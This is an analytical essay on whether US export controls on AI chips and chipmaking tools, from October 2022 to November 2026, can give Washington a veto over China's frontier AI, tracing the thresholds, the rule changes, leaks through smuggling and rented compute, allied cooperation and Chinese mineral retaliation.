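# Can a technological lead give one state a veto over another's frontier AI? The record of US chip export controls

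## What a veto over frontier AI would require

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls, which are legal rules that forbid a sale abroad or require a licence for it. They are meant to hold China back in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build most of those models. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot.

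Washington has changed its chip export rules many times and has sometimes loosened them, but every version assumes that the United States and its allies are far enough ahead in compute to decide how much of it China gets. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training or running AI models. *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, described the aim of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan as denying advanced AI compute to foreign adversaries. Denial is a demanding aim, and whether a technological lead is enough to achieve it depends on what exactly the lead is supposed to do.

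### Lead, delay and veto

People who argue about the controls often run together being ahead of a rival, delaying it, and deciding what it may have. A few dates keep these apart. Suppose American developers reach some capability on date A, for instance a model that finds and exploits software flaws without human help. Chinese developers would reach the same capability on date C if they could buy any chip they liked. With the controls in force they reach it on date D. Then:

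lead = D − A

delay = D − C

A veto is neither of these quantities. It is the power to settle whether D comes at all.

The size of the American lead doesn't show how long the controls have delayed China. If C and D fall on the same day, the controls have caused no delay, however far ahead the United States may be. If China would otherwise have overtaken the United States, the controls might delay it by three years and still leave only a narrow American lead. Nobody can observe C, which is why much of the dispute is about what China would have done without the controls. Tarun Chhabra, a former White House official now at Anthropic, treats that as the right question in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

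"Capability" can also mean either training a model or running it at scale. A laboratory may train an excellent model and still lack the chips to run it for millions of users. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) makes this distinction and argues that the controls hampered wide use more than training. A state could therefore hold something like a veto over a rival's large-scale use of AI without being able to stop the rival from having the model.

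Most defenders of the controls, when they speak carefully, claim only that the controls delay China's progress. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, describes them as built to "slow, shrink, and degrade" that progress, not to erase it. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says it does not expect a perfect embargo. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs contrasts Cold War controls, which denied an adversary particular weapons or technologies, with today's, which aim to slow a whole industry.

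Talk of a veto has continued anyway. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) interpreted a Biden-era rule that capped chip sales to most of the world as a signal that the United States was "willing and able" to control access to compute. The rule did not last through its first summer. Beijing sees US policy as a bid for more than control over access. In September 2026, its Commerce Ministry accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly of the AI industry, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

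### What a frontier model needs, and who can refuse it

A trained model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. To produce them, a developer needs chips, memory, data centers, electricity, data and skilled people. Serving the model to customers also requires chips. CSIS puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model might take millions by 2030.

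Chip design is mostly American. Nvidia leads, AMD and Intel compete with it, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. Huawei is the main Chinese designer. The US government can refuse to license the sale of finished chips or of the specialised software that turns a circuit design into instructions for a factory.

The leading chip manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan, followed by Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. SMIC is China's nearest equivalent. The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits with very short-wavelength light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the tools, which cost over $100 million each, so the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain falls under Dutch law. AI Frontiers reports that the United States began pressing the Dutch in 2018 to keep these tools from SMIC, which would otherwise have received its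 first in 2019. Japan also makes advanced chipmaking tools. Meanwhile, SMIC has got further than experts expected with an older generation of lithography by exposing each layer several times.

Feith thinks chipmaking equipment may be the most important item to control, because it gives China the ability to make its own chips later, not just compute now. He worries that Dutch and Japanese firms still sell China tools, parts and servicing that American firms are barred from selling.

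AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. South Korean firms make most of it. China's CXMT is trying to catch up without EUV tools. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei was still buying or smuggling most of the memory for its AI processors from abroad in mid-2025.

Data centres make a veto harder to enforce, because a chip's owner and its user need not be in the same country. Export law traditionally applies when an object crosses a border, but a Chinese company can rent time on chips in Malaysia or, in Feith's example, in Ashburn, Virginia, without importing them. To deny it that compute, a government has to regulate a service, which means finding out who cloud companies' customers are.

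A developer that keeps its model's weights private can turn customers away. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that Anthropic had barred users in China and any company majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever it is based. The government can also intervene. In June 2026 BIS sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to its model Claude Fable 5, and the company took the model offline (ChinaTalk, *Emergency Pod*). But a developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up the power to refuse access. Even when the weights are private, a competitor can copy some of the model's capabilities by training a new model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

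Washington cannot withhold engineers or electricity from China, which trains its own engineers and has plenty of electricity. Chhabra's testimony calls advanced chips and the tools that make them the most significant "controllable factor" in whether China catches up. They are the most important ingredient of AI that Washington can restrict, whether or not they are the most important overall. But Washington can restrict many of these chips and tools only through the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments, or through rules that claim authority over foreign goods containing American technology.

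### Four conditions

For a lead in this chain to amount to a veto, four things have to hold at once.

For a veto to work, the withheld input has to be necessary. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, illustrates why compute might be. He supposes that a model costing $1 million to train solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. But methods also improve, and an advance that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. The compute needed for any fixed capability therefore keeps falling, even while the newest capability needs more than ever. Withholding chips might greatly hinder China from matching this year's best model but do little to stop it from matching last year's. If the capability that worries Washington is already a year old, the withheld chips may no longer be necessary.

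A veto also requires that leaks and substitutes not supply the missing input while the lead lasts. The leaks are smuggling, remote access, purchases by overseas subsidiaries, orders placed with foreign factories through intermediaries, and distillation. The substitutes are Chinese chips and more efficient methods. National chip totals are a poor measure of how much leakage is too much. CSIS argues that China only has to concentrate enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match American capabilities. On that view, the United States could hold several times as many chips as China and still fail to keep it from obtaining a frontier model.

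A veto also requires a lead that is long relative to the time a capability takes to matter. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, puts China's top models "several months or more" behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reckons that a regime could put a new military capability into the field in weeks, in which case several months would be a long lead. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet-policy scholars, finds it hard to imagine a lead of six or nine months in chips deciding a war between the two countries. It draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who holds that national power comes from using a technology across an economy, which takes years. A delay would be as good as a veto if it outlasted the period in which the capability is decisive, but it is worth very little if it ends before anyone has put the capability to use.

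Finally, the United States and its allies have to keep refusing to sell, which costs money and invites retaliation. Feith reports that the Trump administration blocked sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, and that it shelved a rule covering the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms after Beijing threatened to retaliate. China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, metals used in missiles, drones and many other products. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes Washington's main difficulty as holding China back without provoking it to cut these supplies. Allies also have to weigh the risk of retaliation and the interests of their own exporters.

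Each of these four conditions may seem plausible, but a veto needs all of them. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of a veto would be about 41%. They are not independent, since leaks shorten the lead and a shorter lead makes the refusal look less worthwhile. A delay requires much less, because some leakage, substitution or wavering would shorten it without eliminating it.

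### The main positions

Feith argues for enforcement on the grounds that compute is China's "principal chokepoint" and that America's large advantage in it will last only if policy preserves it. He concedes more about the leaks than many critics of the controls do, discussing smuggled chips, rented chips, loose rules on tools and distilled models. He concludes that each has a remedy and matches the leaks to bills before the Senate, including the Chip Security Act for smuggling, the Remote Access Security Act for rented compute and the MATCH Act for chipmaking tools. He thinks the controls have worked where they have hit a real bottleneck, above all EUV. His argument depends heavily on Congress passing these bills and on their enforcement by an agency he describes as drifting.

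FDD sets a lower bar for success. It argues that controls can work despite some smuggling because smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches at high prices, while training a large model requires many matching chips for weeks. It also counts the black market as a sign that the controls are working. A thriving black market does show that buyers cannot get the chips more cheaply by legal means, but not that only small amounts get through. A count of the smuggled chips could disprove FDD's claim that they arrive in small batches.

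In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes that Huawei produces well above the highest public estimates and still finds it falling further behind Nvidia in total computing power each year. He calculates that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. If he is right, Chinese chips could not replace American ones within the span of any lead now under discussion, and selling American chips to China is the quickest way for the United States to give up its advantage. His calculation covers only the chips China can make, however, and China also buys, rents and smuggles foreign ones.

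Amodei puts the stakes highest. In January 2025 he expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that there would be two AI powers if China could get that many chips and, at least for a while, only one if it could not. He thinks even a temporary lead might become lasting, because AI can help to build better AI. DeepSeek's cheap and capable models did not change his view. Developers spend what they save through efficiency on training better models, he argued, so the side with more chips stays ahead. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was proposing a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking tools among its members and deny them to everyone else. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines of the Second World War.

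The refusal Amodei describes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* is conditional, since a country could join the coalition by meeting its standards, and he hopes all eventually will. In 2025 he also wrote that the aim was to prevent military dominance, not to keep the medical and scientific benefits of AI from anyone. That would be harder to manage than a plain embargo, because the same chips serve both purposes. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he again asked Washington to withhold chips and tools and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. His company competes with the Chinese developers that the controls constrain.

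Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025 for *The Cairo Review*, he traces it to researchers who wanted to restrict compute so that nobody could misuse advanced AI, and who then narrowed their attention to China. He argues that the controls reduce revenue and research budgets at American and allied chip companies, provoke Chinese retaliation in critical minerals, and remove any chance of common safety rules. He also warns of a danger that supporters of the controls seldom discuss: if Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to a decisive advance using chips made in Taiwan, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, he also objects that controls meant for a few critical technologies have spread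 across much of the chip industry.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, reaches the same conclusion with an argument about the market. The Internet Governance Project reports his view that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them and drawing on other strengths, such as energy, while American companies lose the sales that pay for their research. He calls the comparison of chips with nuclear bombs "lousy". Nvidia would profit from the sales, but that does not make his argument wrong. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* makes a similar argument about Huawei, which gained customers in China when American supply became uncertain.

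Huang and Triolo disagree with the controls' defenders about whether China would build its own chip industry more slowly if it could buy American chips freely. FDD says it would not, and points out that China's state chip fund dates from 2014, years before the controls. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes a government that buys American chips for now while it builds replacements, so sales would help it do both. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* takes a middle view, that China's drive to build its own chips predates the controls but has sped up because of them.

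Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls limit Chinese companies but denies that they can dictate who develops AI. It argues that demand makes smuggling profitable, that better methods get more out of each chip, and that the benefits of AI go increasingly to whoever spreads it through an economy, often with smaller models. Chatham House would add controls on large training runs, cloud customers and the use of models, reasoning that a rival would struggle to get round all of them together. These might well delay a rival further, but they would also require more of allies, whom Chatham House describes as already unsure what Washington will do next.

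Chatham House and CSIS agree that controls cannot seal China off, but they disagree about whether the controls will become more or less effective. Chatham House thinks that chips were once a chokepoint and that AI is becoming less dependent on them. CSIS thinks that China can piece together enough chips for now, but expects this to fail when a single model requires millions. Which view is right depends on whether the compute required at the frontier grows faster than China's supply and its savings from better methods.

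*If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (Brookings, February 2026) argues that the value of the controls depends on how soon superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, will arrive. If it is close, and only the best chips can produce it, then delaying China by a few years might give the United States a permanent advantage, and a blockade makes sense. If it is far off, the controls mainly shut American companies out of the largest chip market in the world. The article judged that progress had stalled and so favoured looser rules. That judgement now looks wrong. In April Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, and Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The article's conditional reasoning still holds, but it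 now supports tighter controls than the article favoured, provided that a lack of chips is still what prevents China from building the next such model.

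## The US chip rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The willingness to keep refusing is the easiest to check of the four conditions for a veto, because a dated rule or announcement records each refusal and each retreat. The rules are technical, and their effect depends largely on exactly where they set their limits.

### How a chip control works

BIS's Export Administration Regulations define AI chips by performance, so a company cannot escape them by renaming a product. Since October 2023 two numbers have decided whether a chip needs a licence for China:

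total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A chip can do more calculations per second when each one uses shorter, less precise numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) adjusts for this by multiplying operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its performance density (TPP divided by area) is about 19. A data-centre chip falls under the strictest control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The H100 has more than three times the 4,800 TPP and more than three times the 5.92 density. A lower band covers weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400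 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The density test stops buyers from wiring together many small chips that each stay below the limit on total performance. A designer can lower a chip's density by spreading the same circuits over more silicon, but then every chip costs more to make.

Exporting a chip above the threshold requires a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on how BIS has said it will treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can show a good reason for an exception, while under case-by-case review it is open to granting the licence. BIS can therefore reverse a policy by changing how it treats applications, without changing the thresholds.

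Besides the thresholds, which apply to goods, the US keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions to which exporters may not send American goods without a licence, even goods that anyone else could buy freely. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, explains that a listed company can get around the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary, because they bind only the companies on the list.

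TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a Chinese company could order a chip of its own design from the same factory. Washington controls such goods through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to an item made abroad if its maker used American technology, software or tools to produce it. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip. A controlled chip also stays under US law after someone builds it into a foreign server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

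### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the rules

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and a link of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia cut the link to 400 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then did the same to the H100 to make the H800, which matched the original's speed at the arithmetic used in AI training. A slower link slows training when thousands of chips train one model together, but good engineers can recover part of the lost speed.

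A year later BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). The A800 and H800 now needed export licences, which were subject to a presumption of denial. Nvidia designed the H20 with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9, just below the lower band's thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2.

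The H20 does about a seventh as much arithmetic per second as the H100, but it reads from memory faster, at about 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. A chip answering users' questions spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so the H20 was good for running models, though weak for training them. The thresholds measured only arithmetic, and until April 2025 Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence.

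### From the first rule to the diffusion framework

The main changes to the US rules up to November 2026 were:

| Date | What Washington did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips and the tools for making them | Tighter |
| 17 October 2023 | Adopted performance density and extended licensing to 43 countries | Tighter |
| 2 December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more tools, and added 140 names to the Entity List | Tighter |
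| January 2025 | Issued the diffusion framework and a rule on foreign chip factories | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the diffusion framework | Looser |
| July 2025 | Promised licences for the H20 | Looser |
| 29 September 2025 | Extended Entity List limits to majority-owned and half-owned subsidiaries | Tighter |
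| November 2025 | Refused the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip | Unchanged |
| 10 November 2025 | Suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year | Looser |
| 15 January 2026 | Opened the H200 to case-by-case licensing | Looser |
| 31 May 2026 | Confirmed that foreign units of Chinese firms need licences | Tighter, or a clarification |
| 19 November 2026 | Restricted remote access, five more destinations and foreign-made designs | Tighter |

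Under the Biden administration, each rule mostly fixed problems in the previous one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the October 2023 package as an effort to close loopholes and predicts updates at least once a year after that. The package extended licensing requirements to countries through which Chinese buyers might route chips, and required sellers to notify BIS before exporting some chips that fell just short of the limits. BIS said the 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to keep China from buying advanced chips and from making those "critical for military advantage".

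In December 2024 BIS created a separate control on high-bandwidth memory through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published in the Federal Register. The limit was two gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the memory stack, low enough to cover all the high-bandwidth memory then in production. Since South Korean firms make most of it, the control would have achieved little without the foreign direct product rule. On the same day BIS added 140 names to the Entity List, as *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) records. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* gives the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry, which are more modest aims than a veto.

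The diffusion framework of 13 January 2025 came closer to a veto. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world except to a group of 18 allies. Most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, while BIS would presume denial for China and others under US arms embargoes. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an allowance for small buyers of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Companies with a worldwide permit had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the framework also covered the weights of the most advanced private models.

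Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Days before, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and allied governments over the framework's effects. At the same time, BIS issued guidance warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere "risks violating" US rules, and that supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms could be a warning sign of military use. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that BIS offered no plan for a replacement. The framework remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

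### The H20, the B30A and the H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. This addressed the weakness in the thresholds. In July, after about three months of refusal, the administration promised to issue licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China.

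President Trump also said in August that he might allow a weakened version of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Nvidia was preparing such a chip, the B30A. In November, according to press reports at the time, the White House told federal agencies that it would not permit the sale.

A month later, however, on 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, the best chip of the older generation, to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25% of the proceeds. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) cites that announcement as the origin of the rule that followed, which also covers AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and much faster memory. In nine months Washington went from forbidding a chip with a TPP of about 2,370 to considering licences for one with nearly seven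 times as much.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It kept the 2023 thresholds but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips above them that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The written conditions are strict. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists proof that American customers have enough supply, testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, and checks on who the customer is and who can use the chips remotely. The total TPP of a product shipped to China must also stay below half the total TPP of that product bought by American customers.

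The testing requirement helps the government collect its 25%. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips that must be tested in an American laboratory before going to China become imports. In the same week, Trump put a 25% tariff on imported chips of this class. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff and the export rule use the same performance thresholds. The Treasury therefore earns revenue from sales that the same government had treated as too dangerous to permit a year earlier. Beijing also limited purchases, so a US licence did not guarantee a sale.

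The change of method may outlast the H200. A fixed threshold gets stricter every year without being amended, because the best chips move further above it. If China can buy chips about a generation behind the best, its allowance grows as the best chips improve. The January rule contains a fixed ceiling of 21,000, but BIS set it with the H200 in mind and could raise it for a later chip. This kind of policy keeps China behind but isn't designed to stop it from reaching any particular level of compute.

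### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies had been renting chips while Washington argued about which ones to sell. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this gap in the rules to October 2023, when BIS barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly cover rented compute. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

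Even the rules on outright purchases caused confusion. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that Blackwell chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggests that Chinese firms may have used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips without a licence for eighteen months. It also reports that Trump officials disagreed over whether this loophole had ever existed.

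BIS released a much broader rule on 16 November, which took effect three days later. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP to about 750 H100s or H200s. That is a small fraction of the number of chips used to train GPT-4, though GPT-4's chips were older and slower.

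The limit applies to one data centre or to several that are linked and share work. A Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, enough to run smaller models or try out ideas. To train a frontier model, it would have to connect the sites, and the limit would then apply to them as a group.

BIS attaches the licence to the chip and does not claim to license the renting itself. A data centre that begins serving Chinese customers above the limit has made a new transfer that needs permission, even if it bought its chips lawfully years ago. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences or "face future export restrictions". Suppliers must find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to provide that information, BIS will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use,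 according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers companies that train models for a Chinese client.

Exports of nearly all advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies there with American parents are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. BIS may also punish governments that tolerate evasion, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and a lower export status among the possible penalties. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres in the country would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

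The rule also covers chips that foreign factories make to other companies' designs. Since January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required factories to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless someone trustworthy can vouch that it isn't. The concern was that a Chinese designer might order AI chips from TSMC through an intermediary. The November rule removes or narrows several ways of overcoming the presumption when the designer or its parent company is in China, various other countries of concern, or one of the five newly named countries. An unapproved designer's AI chips now need a licence for any destination.

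This part also affects friendly countries such as Israel, whose designers cannot qualify for the easier category of "authorized" designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for any Israeli designers that lack full approval. In an April rule, BIS had extended the deadline for approved-designer applications to 31 December 2026 (BIS, 2026).

The exemptions are considerable. A data centre may serve Chinese customers without a licence if those customers use the compute only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, and the data centre files the required information. ByteDance and Alibaba both depend on such systems, and the chips that run them can also train language models, so this exemption relies on honest reporting. The United Arab Emirates keeps the presumption of approval that it received in July. BIS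 has promised case-by-case review for data centres with Chinese customers but has not published the factors it will weigh. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists those factors among the main open questions. Under the current text, BIS could approve most applications or refuse them all.

BIS also asserted in the November rule that the October 2023 wording had prohibited large-scale renting all along. If that is right, many data-centre operators in south-east Asia have been breaking US law for three years. Morrison Foerster call the assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". The assertions may give BIS some leverage over companies that now need its approval, but they also imply that Washington failed to enforce its own prohibition while the data centres were being built.

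The same rule finally removed the diffusion framework, including its control on model weights. The replacement names fewer countries and sets no national caps, but it rests on the same premise that the United States may decide who uses American chips abroad.

### Chipmaking machines and the allies

The controls on machines have been steadier. In October 2022 BIS restricted the American tools, parts and expertise that Chinese factories needed to make advanced chips. American suppliers such as Applied Materials immediately lost sales, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling. Washington reached an understanding with both governments in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July, and the Netherlands began requiring them in September for ASML's better immersion lithography machines, the generation before EUV. Chinese factories therefore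 had most of a year to order tools they could see would soon be unavailable.

The United States and its allies have each adjusted their controls to align with the other's. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (October 2023) added equipment that the allies had begun to restrict, which Mondaq interpreted as an attempt at parity. The rule also claimed US authority over some older ASML machines if they contained any American parts. The Dutch government disliked having Washington license a Dutch company's exports, and in September 2024 it brought those machines under its own licensing instead.

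With the December 2024 rule, Washington went further and claimed authority over many foreign-made tools that contain even one chip produced with American technology, as nearly all of them do. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. Washington could in principle have applied the rule to ASML, but that would have caused a quarrel with the Dutch government. It chose to rely on allied cooperation instead, which left open the gaps that Feith complained about.

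### China's retaliation and the Shenzhen meeting

Beijing responded to the memory rule within a day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025, as the two countries raised tariffs against each other, it put licensing controls on seven rare earths, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China's hold on some of these materials is stronger than America's hold on chips. China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025, but only 36% of the world's mined antimony, according to the US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

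The subsidiaries rule is the clearest case of retaliation changing American policy. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, closing the gap that Swanson describes. On 9 October China announced new controls on rare earths and the magnets that contain them. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended those controls, and on 10 November BIS suspended its own rule for a year, six weeks after it took effect. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) lays out this sequence. No earlier American export control had been suspended so quickly in response to a Chinese one, though the deal also covered tariffs, so the minerals may not have been the only reason.

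The remote-access rule appeared on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule broke understandings between the two leaders. The meeting was friendly, but it produced no breakthrough on chips and left the rule intact. Trump distinguished the most sophisticated chips from less advanced ones that American companies might go on selling, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

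Beijing then kept the truce. On 24 November it extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January 2027, and it had already extended the pause on its newer rare-earth controls to 10 January. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on supplying US military users never lapsed. The general licensing requirements also stayed in force. Both suspensions expire before the February deadline for data centres to obtain their licences, so Beijing can see how BIS treats the first applications before deciding whether to renew. *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*, from the Pakistani outlet BOL News, also reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the rule, but other outlets have not confirmed this.

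### Who decides in Washington

BIS said in its announcement that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026). BIS normally presents its rules as its own work, so the wording suggests that it did not want credit for the policy. According to an economist at the bank Natixis quoted in The Straits Times, officials in Beijing saw divisions in the administration behind the new restrictions and hoped to work through the US officials friendlier to China.

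Jensen Huang, the best-known critic of the controls, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule came out, so the rule's supporters faced a weakened opponent. He had come under scrutiny for his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents compute to Chinese customers. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but the allegations are unproven. Trump helped secure Huang's return on 23 November. It is unclear how far the affair influenced the rule's timing, but the 132-page regulation was probably in preparation well before the affair.

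Congress has mostly pushed for tighter controls but has not yet taken the decision on chip sales away from the president. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. That act would give BIS explicit power over rented compute, which would give the November rule a clearer legal basis. A House committee also approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales.

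The Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location, so that a chip sold to Malaysia but running in Shanghai could be detected. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking tools and extend US rules to their companies if they did not. Both bills were still before the Senate when Feith testified in 2026. In June, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) called for continued updating of semiconductor controls and described them as a bipartisan priority. Democrats gained ground in the November midterm elections and have signalled that they will press the administration for stricter controls when the new Congress meets in January.

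### How steady the refusal has been

Washington's willingness to keep refusing sales to China has varied by product. No administration has allowed China to buy EUV machines, and nearly every revision of the rules has added restrictions on other chipmaking tools. The memory control has been in place since December 2024. Washington has also withheld Blackwell chips, despite Nvidia's lobbying and Trump's hint that he might allow a weaker version. It has kept refusing to sell these products through a change of president and a trade war.

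Washington has repeatedly changed its policy on selling Hopper chips to China. Within about two years it permitted the H20, required licences for it, promised the licences and then opened the way for the far stronger H200. The October 2025 truce, the US government's share of the revenue and the argument by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology explain these reversals better than security does, since none followed from a finding that the chips had become harmless. A Chinese company planning a data centre could reasonably expect that a chip Washington refused this year might be on sale within two years.

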